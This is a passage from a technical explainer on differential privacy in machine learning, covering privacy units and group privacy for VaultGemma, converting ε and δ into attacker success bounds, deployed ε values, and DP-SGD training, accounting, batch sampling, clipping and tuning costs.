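VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its training data contain about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code and scientific articles. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words.

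Sequences don't match documents one to one, because Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several to train efficiently. It also drew more heavily on some sources than others, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Under the guarantee, repeated sequences count as separate units.

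Suppose a web page about someone's illness fills one sequence, and that sequence occurs seven times. Group privacy gives the guarantee for k copies together:

ε_k = kε  and  δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

| Sequences with the same information | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

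With seven copies, the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million and δ is almost 190,000 times its original value. With 13 copies, δ exceeds 1, and even a program that publishes all its data would satisfy the guarantee. A blogger, or the defendant in a widely reported trial, could easily appear in hundreds of sequences, so the stated guarantee implies no useful limit for them.

This gap limits what Google can prove, but it is not evidence of a leak. Google found no memorised passages when it prompted the model with samples of its training text. The gap is hard to close for web text. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that one person's information can appear in many documents and forms, so defining a unit that covers the person is often infeasible. They consider a single document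 more realistic, but the resulting risk figure applies to the document rather than the person.

### Records, users and time periods

Companies that collect data through accounts are in a better position because they know who supplied each record. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, distinguish event-level guarantees, which cover one data point, such as a film someone watched, from user-level guarantees, which cover a user's whole viewing history. A user-level guarantee keeps ε from building up over many records by capping each user's total influence and scaling the noise to that cap. This means adding more noise or making less use of the data from the heaviest users.

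Even a guarantee described as "user-level" may not treat all of a person's data as one unit. The guarantee for word suggestions on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, covers all the data from one device, so the ε for somebody who types on a phone and a tablet can be up to twice the stated value. A user-level guarantee also covers only the data the user supplied. If five friends discuss Alice's diagnosis in their own messages, those messages belong to the friends' units, and Alice's guarantee does not cover them.

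Many units also cover only a limited period. Apple's emoji statistics have an ε of 4 per report, with at most one report a day, so a user's total ε can reach 120 over 30 days under simple addition. The Wikimedia Foundation's historical page-view statistics for 2017 to 2023 have an ε of 1 for 30 page views a day, so a reader who opened 90 pages in a day has an ε of 3 for that day.

Khavkin and Toch's list includes a LinkedIn system that answers analysts' questions about how members engage with content. Its ε is 0.15 for a single query and 34.9 for all the queries one analyst may make in a month. Both figures are correct, and a press release could quote either. Two analysts who pool their answers could learn more than the monthly figure allows for one.

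### Protecting only chosen attributes

Sometimes only part of a record is sensitive. A developer who trains an image generator on photographs of cars may want to hide the number plates but not the cars. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes "feature differential privacy" for such cases. The developer divides each record into a public and a private part. Two datasets then count as neighbours only if they differ in one record and the public part of that record is the same in both. Label differential privacy, which protects only the answer a model learns to predict, is a special case.

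Training can then use the public part without noise, which helps accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image generator on animal faces and treated a blurred copy of each picture as public. At ε = 8, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) was 101.9, compared with 286.7 under ordinary differential privacy.

They also prove that, at the same ε, the guarantee limits an attacker's ability to guess the private part as much as ordinary differential privacy does. But it does not necessarily limit membership inference, because the public part may identify someone by itself. Their example is the Batmobile, which identifies its owner even without a number plate. The software that separates the two parts can also make mistakes, such as missing a plate.

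A guarantee that covers only private attributes can also leave people open to profiling. Suppose a clinic treats HIV status as private and prescriptions as public. The model may then memorise and reveal that a patient takes antiretroviral drugs, from which anyone can infer the diagnosis. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits only what an attacker learns beyond the public attributes. Such a guarantee is therefore suitable only when the public attributes are harmless to reveal and predict the private ones poorly.

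### From ε to an attacker's chance of success

Once the privacy unit is fixed, the next choice is how small ε should be. The factor e^ε is hard to interpret as a risk, but treating membership inference as a statistical test makes this easier. An attacker trying to tell whether Alice's record was in the training data can wrongly conclude that it was (a false alarm) or that it was not (a miss), and reducing false alarms increases misses.

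The trade-off curve f describes this exchange. For each false-alarm rate α, f(α) is a miss rate that no test can beat. If the release reveals nothing, f(α) = 1 − α, which is what random guessing achieves. If it reveals everything, f(α) = 0. An (ε, δ) guarantee is equivalent to the curve

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}

Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same curve limits attacks that guess an attribute, reconstruct a record or single a person out:

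attacker's success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the success rate of the attacker's best guess without the release. If the release is computed without the target's record, an attacker who sees it still guesses correctly with at most the baseline probability. The curve limits how much putting the record back can raise the probability of any event, including a correct guess. The proof assumes that the attacker already knows every other record, so general patterns, such as the link between smoking and lung disease, count towards the baseline.

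Suppose the attacker wants to know Alice's occupation, and 100 occupations are equally likely, so the baseline is 1%. At ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the second expression in the formula is 1 − 7.39 × 0.01, or 0.926, and the third is 0.134. So f(0.01) is 0.926, and the attacker succeeds at most 7.4% of the time. At ε = 10, the second expression is negative and the third is 0.00004, so the limit on success is over 99.99%, which is too high to be of any use to Alice.

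The limit depends heavily on how hard the secret is to guess. An attacker guessing a random six-digit code starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and even at ε = 10 that chance can rise to at most about 2.2%. This helps explain why a large ε can still prevent an attacker from reconstructing long or unusual records, yet give no useful limit for a trait with few possible values.

An (ε, δ) pair is also a crude summary of a mechanism. Its limits must hold for the worst procedure that meets the definition, and the usual noise mechanisms are much better than that. For one release with Gaussian noise, the exact curve is known. The table compares the limits from ε and δ alone with those from the exact curve, at δ = 0.00001. The last two columns show the attacker's largest gain over the baseline, in percentage points, at the baseline that most favours the attacker.

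| ε | Success among 100 values, from ε and δ | Same, exact curve | Largest gain, from ε and δ | Same, exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 46 | 11 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% | 76 | 20 |
| 4 | 55% | 8.1% | 96 | 36 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 37% | over 99.9 | 68 |

Both calculations use the same noise, with a standard deviation of half the sensitivity at ε = 10 and twice the sensitivity at ε = 2. Training a model takes many noisy steps and has a different curve, which accounting software can calculate. Kulynych and colleagues have released a Python package, riskcal, that turns such curves into risk figures.

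The exact curve also helps when data is repeated a few times. In the same guessing game, a single Gaussian release with VaultGemma's ε and δ would limit an attacker to about 2.3% for one sequence and about 50% for seven copies. With hundreds of copies, it would again give no useful limit.

### The census and noise set by risk

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level statistics from the 2020 US census, which have an ε of 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard analysis based on ε and δ puts the attacker's largest possible gain at over 99 percentage points. An older method based on Rényi differential privacy, another way of measuring privacy loss, gives 73 points, and their method gives 52.

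A gain of 52 points is still large. For example, an attacker's success rate could rise from 24% to 76%. The figure also covers only one of the eight geographical levels in the census release, and the same person's answers contribute to all of them. The better bound shows that the release was safer than its ε suggested, but it does not show that it was safe against every attacker.

An organisation can also choose an acceptable risk first and use the bound to find the least noise that meets it. Kulynych and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They let an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record rise by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline chance. Their bound met this limit with about 20% less noise than the Rényi method, and accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than a coin toss,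 to 70%.

Other tasks gained less. On an image classification task with a limit of 25 points, accuracy rose from 65% to 68%. In a simulated database that answered questions with Laplace noise, the limit was a gain of 20 points from a baseline of 10%. The new bound allowed 15 questions, compared with 5 under the default calculation in a common software package.

The reduction in noise increases ε, so an organisation that has promised a particular ε can't use this method to add less noise. The method helps only organisations that set their limit on attack risk, and how much it helps depends on how loose their previous calculation was.

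### Rare traits and the choice of baseline

The average gain can be very misleading for rare traits. Kulynych and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and report that the census release would raise an attacker's success rate by less than 0.001 percentage points. They don't give the baseline for this figure, but they define it as the success rate of the best blind guess. If the question is whether someone has the disease, the best blind guess is always "no", which is right 99.99% of the time. Even publishing everybody's diagnosis could therefore raise the attacker's success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

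The risk is greater for people who have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10 million have it, and an attacker tests everyone, accepting one false alarm per 10,000 healthy people. On the exact Gaussian curve for ε = 10, the test can flag up to 4.3% of the patients, or about 43, along with about 1,000 healthy people. A flagged person then has a 4.1% chance of being ill, about 400 times the population rate of 0.01%. With one false alarm per million healthy people, the test flags about 3 patients and 10 healthy people, and the chance rises to 23%.

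In both cases, an attacker who declared all flagged people ill would make more mistakes than one who declared everybody healthy, so the attack does not improve the average success rate. But an employer who quietly rejected flagged applicants would still harm both the patients and the healthy people on the list.

For rare and stigmatising traits, limiting the rise in an attacker's suspicion is therefore better than limiting the attacker's average gain. Apart from the allowance δ, the odds can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 2, a suspicion of 0.01% can rise to about 0.07%. At ε = 10, this simple limit on the same suspicion is 69%, and the exact curve shows how often an attacker could get close to it.

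An organisation can also make its risk look small by choosing a low baseline. On the same ε = 10 curve, an attacker with a baseline of 1% reaches at most 37%, while one with a baseline of 16% reaches up to 84%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting the baseline too low could turn the exercise into "privacy theater". They distinguish a "marketer", who targets nobody in particular and knows only how common HIV is in the population, from a "journalist", who looks up the target's background first. They recommend the worst-case baseline for a public model release, because the organisation can't know who will attack.

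### The values organisations use

Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 publications, including 42 on systems that companies, governments and non-profits had deployed. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic papers. Most company values were between 0.5 and 10. The highest government value was 35.62, for US Census Bureau statistics on local businesses.

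These medians do not show that companies protect people better than governments do, because Khavkin and Toch converted the ε of continuing data collection to a daily value where they could, but kept the full ε of one-off releases such as a census. A company that uses an ε of 2.7 a day on the same person's data could reach 81 after 30 days if the daily values are simply added. The figures also mix event-level with user-level guarantees, and local with central noise. Systems with local noise had significantly higher ε values, as one would expect, because local noise reduces accuracy more. The academic median mostly reflects experiments whose results nobody has to use.

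The reasons organisations and researchers gave for their choices are more informative than the medians.

| Reason given for ε | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic papers (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| An unsupported assertion | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice or earlier releases | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Tuning the balance of privacy and accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| A fixed target for accuracy or privacy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
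| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Precedent is weak support for a budget because many earlier budgets were chosen without a stated reason. Israel's Ministry of Health, for example, aimed for a total ε below 10 for its data on births because of earlier releases elsewhere. Calling a budget "cautious" doesn't help much either. The energy company Recurve wrote that it was "erring on the side of caution" with an ε of 6.8 per household per day, which allows one day of a household's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 900.

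The values of ε and δ can also change between research and deployment. Microsoft researchers used ε = 3 as their main setting when they tested an algorithm for email reply suggestions. The company then deployed it at ε = 4, the most its internal policy allows for one user over six months. Khavkin and Toch describe this as a 33% weakening, which matches the increase in ε, but e^ε rose from 20 to 55 and δ became 1,000 times larger. For Google Trends, Google lowered ε from 6 in tests to 2 per search query in the live system. It also excluded queries from fewer than 50 people. Because this budget applies to each query, a user who makes many different searches still accumulates privacy loss.

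Khavkin and Toch found no system that let people choose their own ε. The organisation holding the data made the choice every time.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-226, is meant to help buyers judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. It arranges the factors that determine real protection in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes as "privacy hazards". According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the guide treats the user as the safest default unit, warns that event-level guarantees can be surprisingly weak, and advises organisations to publish their parameters. Following this advice would have prevented much of the confusion in Khavkin and Toch's sample.

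### A procedure for setting the unit, ε and δ

Khavkin and Toch suggest a workflow that begins with defining the analysis and ends with documenting the choice. An organisation could apply it as follows.

1. Choose the unit according to who could be harmed. If the worry is that outsiders will learn something about a customer, the unit should be everything that customer supplied, over the whole period in which the organisation will use the data. A smaller unit is reasonable if each person supplies only one record. It may be unavoidable if nobody can link the records to people, but the organisation should then say that its guarantee does not cover a person.

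2. Remove duplicates, count how many records each person supplied and set a cap. If the software offers only record-level guarantees, work backwards from the person. With a cap of 20 records and a target of ε = 2 per person, each record needs ε = 0.1 and a δ about 60 times smaller than the target for the person.

3. Fix δ before comparing values of ε. It should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of units, and Khavkin and Toch mention 1/n² as a common rule. By this standard, VaultGemma's δ is not especially small: 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than 1/n. The choice also changes ε itself. The Gaussian noise that gives ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 gives an ε of about 14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

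4. List the traits an attacker might want, and estimate how well an informed attacker could guess each one without the release. Use the worst-case baseline if the model will be public.

5. Set a limit on the risk and convert it to ε. If an attacker guessing among 100 equally likely values should succeed at most 5% of the time, the simple formula requires an ε of about 1.6. The exact curve for one Gaussian release allows about 2.8 at δ = 0.00001. For rare traits, limit the rise in the odds as well, and use whichever ε is smaller.

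6. Divide that ε among all planned uses of the data, including retraining, trial runs and published statistics. Microsoft's limit of 4 per user over six months is one example of such a rule. It still needs a decision about what happens in the seventh month, when the same user's data may be used again.

7. Test whether the model is accurate enough within the limit. If it isn't, try collecting data from more people or making fewer releases before raising ε. Switching from users to records would make the reported ε look better without protecting anyone, so the unit should stay as it is. If ε does have to rise, recalculate the attack risks and have someone outside the development team approve them.

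8. Publish the unit, the time period, the definition of neighbouring datasets, ε, δ and the cap on contributions. If the organisation also publishes a risk figure, it should state the baseline and explain why a real attacker would not start with a better one.

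## Training a model with differential privacy

Once a developer has chosen a privacy unit and a budget, the standard way to train a model within that budget is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model in many steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of training examples, calculates how the model's error on them changes with each parameter (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. DP-SGD also limits how much any one example can affect a step and adds noise to every step.

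Adding noise to the parameters of a normally trained model rarely works, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that gave DP-SGD its present form. Nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move a neural network's final parameters, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. One example's effect on a single training step is much easier to bound, so DP-SGD adds noise at each step instead.

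### The algorithm

The developer chooses an expected batch size B, a number of steps T, a learning rate η, a clipping limit C and a noise multiplier σ. With N examples in the training set, each step runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch by including each example independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each example i in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average, so this step takes extra memory.
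3. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of gᵢ.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by B to get a noisy average gradient g̃. This must be the expected batch size, because the actual size depends on whether a particular person's example is in the batch.
7. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · g̃.

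The guarantee depends on q, σ and T. Changing C does not change ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C. The update in step 7 is post-processing, so the developer can also change η or pass g̃ to a different optimiser, such as Adam, without changing ε. For a user-level guarantee, an "example" in these steps means everything one user contributed, and the software clips that user's combined gradient.

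### One step by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters, both currently equal to 1, and the batch contains three examples, which is also the expected batch size. The developer sets C = 2, σ = 0.6 and η = 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 8) | 10 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | (1, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 0.6). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per coordinate. If the draws are 0.9 and −1.5, the noisy sum is (2.1, −0.9). Dividing by 3 gives (0.7, −0.3), and the parameters move from (1, 1) to (0.93, 1.03).

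Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (2, 2.33), almost entirely because of the first example. Clipping cut that example's gradient to a fifth of its length, so removing the example would change the sum by a distance of 2 instead of 10. The noise then moved the second parameter the wrong way. Private training needs large batches because they reduce the noise in the average. In a batch of 3,000 with the same mix of gradients, the clipped average would still be (0.4, 0.2), but the noise on it would have a standard deviation of only 0.0004.

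### Why random sampling strengthens the guarantee

An example can affect only the steps that use it, and an attacker doesn't know which steps those are. Suppose that a noisy step is ε-differentially private for the examples in its batch, and that Alice's example enters the batch with probability q. Let P′ be the probability of some output without her data. With probability 1 − q she is left out and the output still has probability P′. With probability q she is in, and the output has probability at most e^ε · P′. Overall, the probability is at most

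(1 − q) · P′ + q · e^ε · P′ = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P′

so the step's ε for the whole dataset is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, that is about 0.017, a reduction of almost 60 times. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling.

The calculation assumes that the sampling is random and that the attacker can't see which records were sampled. A company that publishes training logs showing which records were in each batch loses this part of the protection.

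### Adding up thousands of steps

Privacy accounting combines the small privacy loss at each training step into a total. The usual analysis assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, not just the finished model. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Annamalai that hiding the intermediate steps does not improve the guarantee for neural networks in general.

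Accounting methods differ in how much they record about each step. Abadi and colleagues compared two of them on a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Their results are the second and third totals in the table. The other two totals come from standard formulas applied to the same run.

| Method | What it tracks | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | The largest loss at each step | about 220 |
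| Strong composition | The same, but allowing for chance variation between steps | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant, Rényi DP | Averages that describe the spread of the loss | 1.26 |
| Privacy loss distribution | The whole distribution of the loss | about 0.95 |

The training run and its noise are identical in all four rows. Only the proof improves.

Basic composition adds up the ε of every step, as if each output were the most revealing one possible. In fact, the privacy loss of a step is random. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output with and without Alice's data:

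L = ln(Pr[M(x) = o] / Pr[M(x′) = o])

Some outputs make Alice's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the privacy losses partly cancel. Strong composition uses this to show that the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps rather than linearly. But it uses only each step's ε and δ, not the shape of the noise.

The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced, uses that shape. For a range of values λ, it calculates the logarithm of the average of e^(λL), which adds up exactly over independent steps. At the end, it converts the totals into an ε and picks the λ that gives the smallest one. Rényi DP, which Mironov proposed in 2017, turned this method into a privacy definition in its own right. It measures the loss at several "orders" α, where higher orders give more weight to the worst outputs. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025),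 in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, give the usual conversion:

ε = ε_α + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

where ε_α is the total loss at order α. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) is a simpler relative that covers all orders with one number, ρ. A Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the ρ of several releases adds up, and the total converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). It gains little from random sampling, so it mainly suits methods that don't rely on sampling, such as DP-FTRL, which developers use when they can't sample phones at random.

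All these conversions lose some precision. Accounting with privacy loss distributions (PLDs) preserves most of it by keeping the full distribution of L. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the distribution of a sum is the convolution of the individual distributions, and that the fast Fourier transform lets computers calculate this convolution quickly. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) is an early paper to use this approach. The two neighbouring datasets that are hardest to protect may change with the number of steps, so PLD software works with a "dominating pair", two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any neighbouring datasets.

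PLDs help most when there is little noise. In one setting with σ = 0.5, Rényi DP gives an ε of 3.43 and PLD accounting gives 1.96. Free software does these calculations, so there is little reason to use an older method for new work.

### VaultGemma's settings

Google trained its private language model VaultGemma for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.6143481, according to *VaultGemma*. Dividing the noise by the batch size gives its standard deviation on each coordinate of the averaged gradient:

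σC / B = 0.6143481 · C / 517,989 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ · C

At the same noise multiplier, a batch of 512 would have noise of about 1.2 × 10⁻³ · C per coordinate, roughly 1,000 times as much as with VaultGemma's batch. The length of the noise vector is the noise per coordinate multiplied by the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 32,000 for a model with about a billion parameters. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.04C with VaultGemma's batch, but would have a length of about 38C with a batch of 512. The clipped average can't be much longer than C, so each step with the smaller batch would be almost pure noise.

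The two cases have different values of ε. With 512 sequences per batch, training would use any given sequence far less often, so a developer could lower σ somewhat and keep the same guarantee. The reduction would be far smaller than a thousandfold, because the noise must still hide a sequence whenever training uses it.

Larger batches reduce privacy noise faster than they reduce sampling error. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) splits the variance of the averaged gradient into two parts. The part from the random choice of examples shrinks in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size, while the part from privacy noise, C²σ²/B², shrinks in proportion to 1/B². A batch ten times as large therefore cuts the standard deviation of the privacy noise to a tenth, but that of the sampling error only to about a third.

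If the pool is the full 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence has a chance of q = 517,989 / 12.7 billion, or about 0.00004, of entering a given batch. Over 100,000 steps, training uses it about four times on average:

T · q = 100,000 × 517,989 / 12.7 billion ≈ 4.1

Because the sampling is random, training never uses about 1.7% of the sequences and uses others ten times or more. The stated guarantee of ε = 2 covers this repeated use, but not extra copies of the same text in the pool.

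VaultGemma's guarantee relies heavily on random sampling. If Google had instead gone through the data four times in a fixed order known to the attacker, the training would have been equivalent, for any one sequence, to a single Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 0.614/√4, or 0.307. At VaultGemma's δ, that gives an ε of about 25.

### Shuffled data with the wrong accounting

Most deep learning software shuffles the data, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order, instead of sampling batches as step 1 requires. This is faster because the software doesn't need random access to a huge dataset, and processors run best with batches of constant size. But the accounting formulas assume independent sampling, known as Poisson subsampling. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".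 Many developers have since done the same and reported the resulting ε as if it were exact.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that the error can be large. They considered a single pass through the data in 10,000 batches at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise multiplier | ε if batches are sampled independently | ε if the data is shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
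| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 60,000. Without shuffling, ε would be 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level.

Equal batch sizes let other people's examples reveal which batch contains Alice's. Suppose every other example contributes −1 to a sum, Alice's contributes +1, and each batch has 100 examples. Before noise is added, the batch with Alice's example sums to −98 and every other batch to −100. With little noise, an attacker can often identify her batch, so she loses the protection that uncertainty about it was supposed to provide. When each example is sampled independently, the other examples in a batch reveal nothing about whether hers is there.

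These figures are worst cases, which assume that the attacker knows all the other data and that the data are arranged to help the attack. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, therefore attacked models trained on shuffled data and measured how much they leaked. The largest leak corresponded to about four times the stated ε. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, they measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Many of the violations appeared only with small batches and strong attackers. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who have already released models trained this way, but the guarantee they stated was supposed to cover strong attackers too.

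Privacy is weaker still when a program shuffles only part of the data at a time, or forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. For a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.29 with the first variant and 1.00 with the second. They found these variants in 2.6% of the public code repositories they checked, all for ordinary, non-private training. Developers who add DP to an existing training program can carry them over without noticing.

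Shuffling isn't always worse than independent sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* extends the comparison to several passes through the data and finds that, at large values of ε, independent sampling can need more noise than the best case for shuffling. But nobody can yet calculate the exact ε of shuffled training, which Che and Xu (2026) list as an open problem in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale systems still use shuffling for its speed. Anyone assessing a model should ask how the developer formed the batches, since the stated ε may depend on this more than on any other detail.

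### Sampling methods that match the accounting

*Scalable DP-SGD* proposes truncated Poisson sampling to keep every batch the processor receives the same size. The software samples each example independently, as the formulas require, but sets a maximum batch size, B_max. It fills smaller batches with dummy examples of zero weight and randomly discards the excess from larger ones.

Discarding examples departs slightly from the assumption of independent sampling, and the developer pays for this with a small addition to δ:

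extra δ = T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds B_max]

VaultGemma uses this method. Its hardware processed up to 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per update, about 6,300 more than the expected batch size. The batch size has a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch would have to be almost nine standard deviations above average to exceed 524,288. If that was the maximum, the extra δ is about 10⁻¹², or 1% of VaultGemma's stated δ. The dummy examples take up less than 2% of each batch.

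*Scalable DP-SGD* tested whether the method hurts accuracy by training models to predict clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of about 46 million examples. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar results. With the extra noise that shuffling needs for a valid privacy guarantee, it did worse at small values of ε, even under the most favourable estimate of that noise. Without privacy noise, shuffling did better, probably because random sampling misses many examples, about 37% of them in a run equivalent to one pass through the data.

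*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of all the others. As with shuffling, training uses every example exactly once per pass, but the positions of the other examples no longer reveal anything about where a particular example was placed. In the settings tested, the privacy guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling, and accuracy was comparable to that of shuffling at the same noise level.

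Random allocation generalises this idea by giving each example a random set of exactly k steps out of T. Che and Xu examined when a developer can reuse the Poisson formulas for such methods. Rényi accounting remains valid at whole-number orders of 2 and above, at least for the comparison in which the attacker looks for signs that an example was present. The Poisson privacy loss distribution cannot be reused, because at some thresholds random allocation leaks more than the Poisson formulas allow. A developer should instead calculate random allocation's privacy loss directly, or use Poisson formulas with a slightly higher sampling rate. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) provides tight bounds for the direct calculation.

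### Choosing the clipping limit

Although C does not affect ε, it strongly affects accuracy. As *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains, a large C requires more noise, while a very small one distorts the gradients. In the three-example batch above, C = 10 would leave every gradient intact, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 6 per coordinate, much larger than the second and third gradients. With C = 0.5, the noise would fall to 0.3, but all three gradients would shrink to length 0.5. Their sum would be about (0.15, 0.05), compared with (6, 7) before clipping.

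Gradient lengths also change during training, so a clipping limit C that works at the start may be wrong later. Andrew and colleagues (2021) introduced a method that sets C from the gradients, for example at their median length, which clips about half of them. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed quantile such as the median can leave a bias in the updates however long training continues, so it analyses schedules that change the quantile gradually. A higher quantile reduces the bias but raises C, and with it the noise.

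Gradient lengths are private data too, so measuring them uses some of the privacy budget. *DC-SGD* (2025) builds a noisy histogram of the lengths and splits the budget between the histogram and training. The histogram uses little of the budget because each example changes only one count, by 1.

SlaClip, a 2026 method from researchers at the University of Southampton and Guangzhou University, avoids the separate measurement. According to 机器之心's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026), it appends a few extra coordinates to each gradient that encode how far its length is below C. The extended gradient still has a length of at most C, so the noise that DP-SGD already adds also protects the extra coordinates. After summing the batch, the software can roughly estimate the distribution of gradient lengths and adjust C. SlaClip often had the best or second-best accuracy in its developers' tests and was less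 sensitive to the initial choice of C than earlier adaptive methods.

Other methods change how gradients are clipped. AdaClip, which *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes, shifts and rescales each coordinate before clipping and reverses this after adding noise, so that coordinates with little variation receive less noise. Automatic clipping divides each gradient by its length plus a small constant, usually 0.01, which leaves almost every gradient with a length just below 1. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, describes it as a way to avoid tuning C. This works because, once C is below nearly all the gradient lengths, halving it halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling the learning rate cancels the effect. The drawback is that tiny gradients from examples the model already handles well count almost as much as large ones.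 A variant called per-sample adaptive clipping gives these tiny gradients less weight.

Published gains from such refinements are not always reliable. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 recent techniques for private training on images, including new clipping methods. They reproduced the original results of all 11, but only 7 fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or models. The noise makes results vary from run to run, so a method can appear better because of one lucky run. Automatic clipping is a sensible starting point because it has one fewer setting to tune, and a more elaborate method is worth adopting only if it does better over several runs.

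### The privacy cost of tuning

Developers usually try many combinations of learning rate, batch size and clipping limit, and then release the best model. Each trial uses the private data, and so does the choice between them. Papernot and Thakurta point out in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy* that the whole procedure is differentially private only if the choice of settings is private too. For example, an unusual patient record could make one learning rate perform slightly better than another, and publishing the chosen rate would then reveal something about that record.

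Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, and releases the best. Basic composition gives a total ε of 20. If each run behaves like a single Gaussian release, tighter accounting gives about 5.4. Both totals cover publishing all 20 models, but most developers don't need to publish them all. Papernot and Thakurta refer to a 2019 algorithm by Liu and Talwar that trains several models and releases only the best. For pure differential privacy, its total ε is at most three times that of a single run, however many runs take place, provided that the number of runs is random and the other results stay secret. Scoring the models on private validation records also uses those people's data, so the scores need noise as well.

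The option that uses the least privacy budget is to tune the settings on similar public data and keep the private data for the final run. Tuning smaller models first saves computing time, but it protects privacy only if those models use public data or the privacy budget includes their runs. Google chose VaultGemma's settings by training many smaller models, with seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. The stated ε covers only the final run. If the smaller runs used the same text, the guarantee doesn't cover what the chosen settings reveal about that text. They probably reveal very little, because there are only a handful of settings and 12.7 billion sequences. A hospital that tunes a model on 2,000 patient records has much more reason to include the trial runs in its privacy budget.

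## Adding noise to outputs, text or synthetic data

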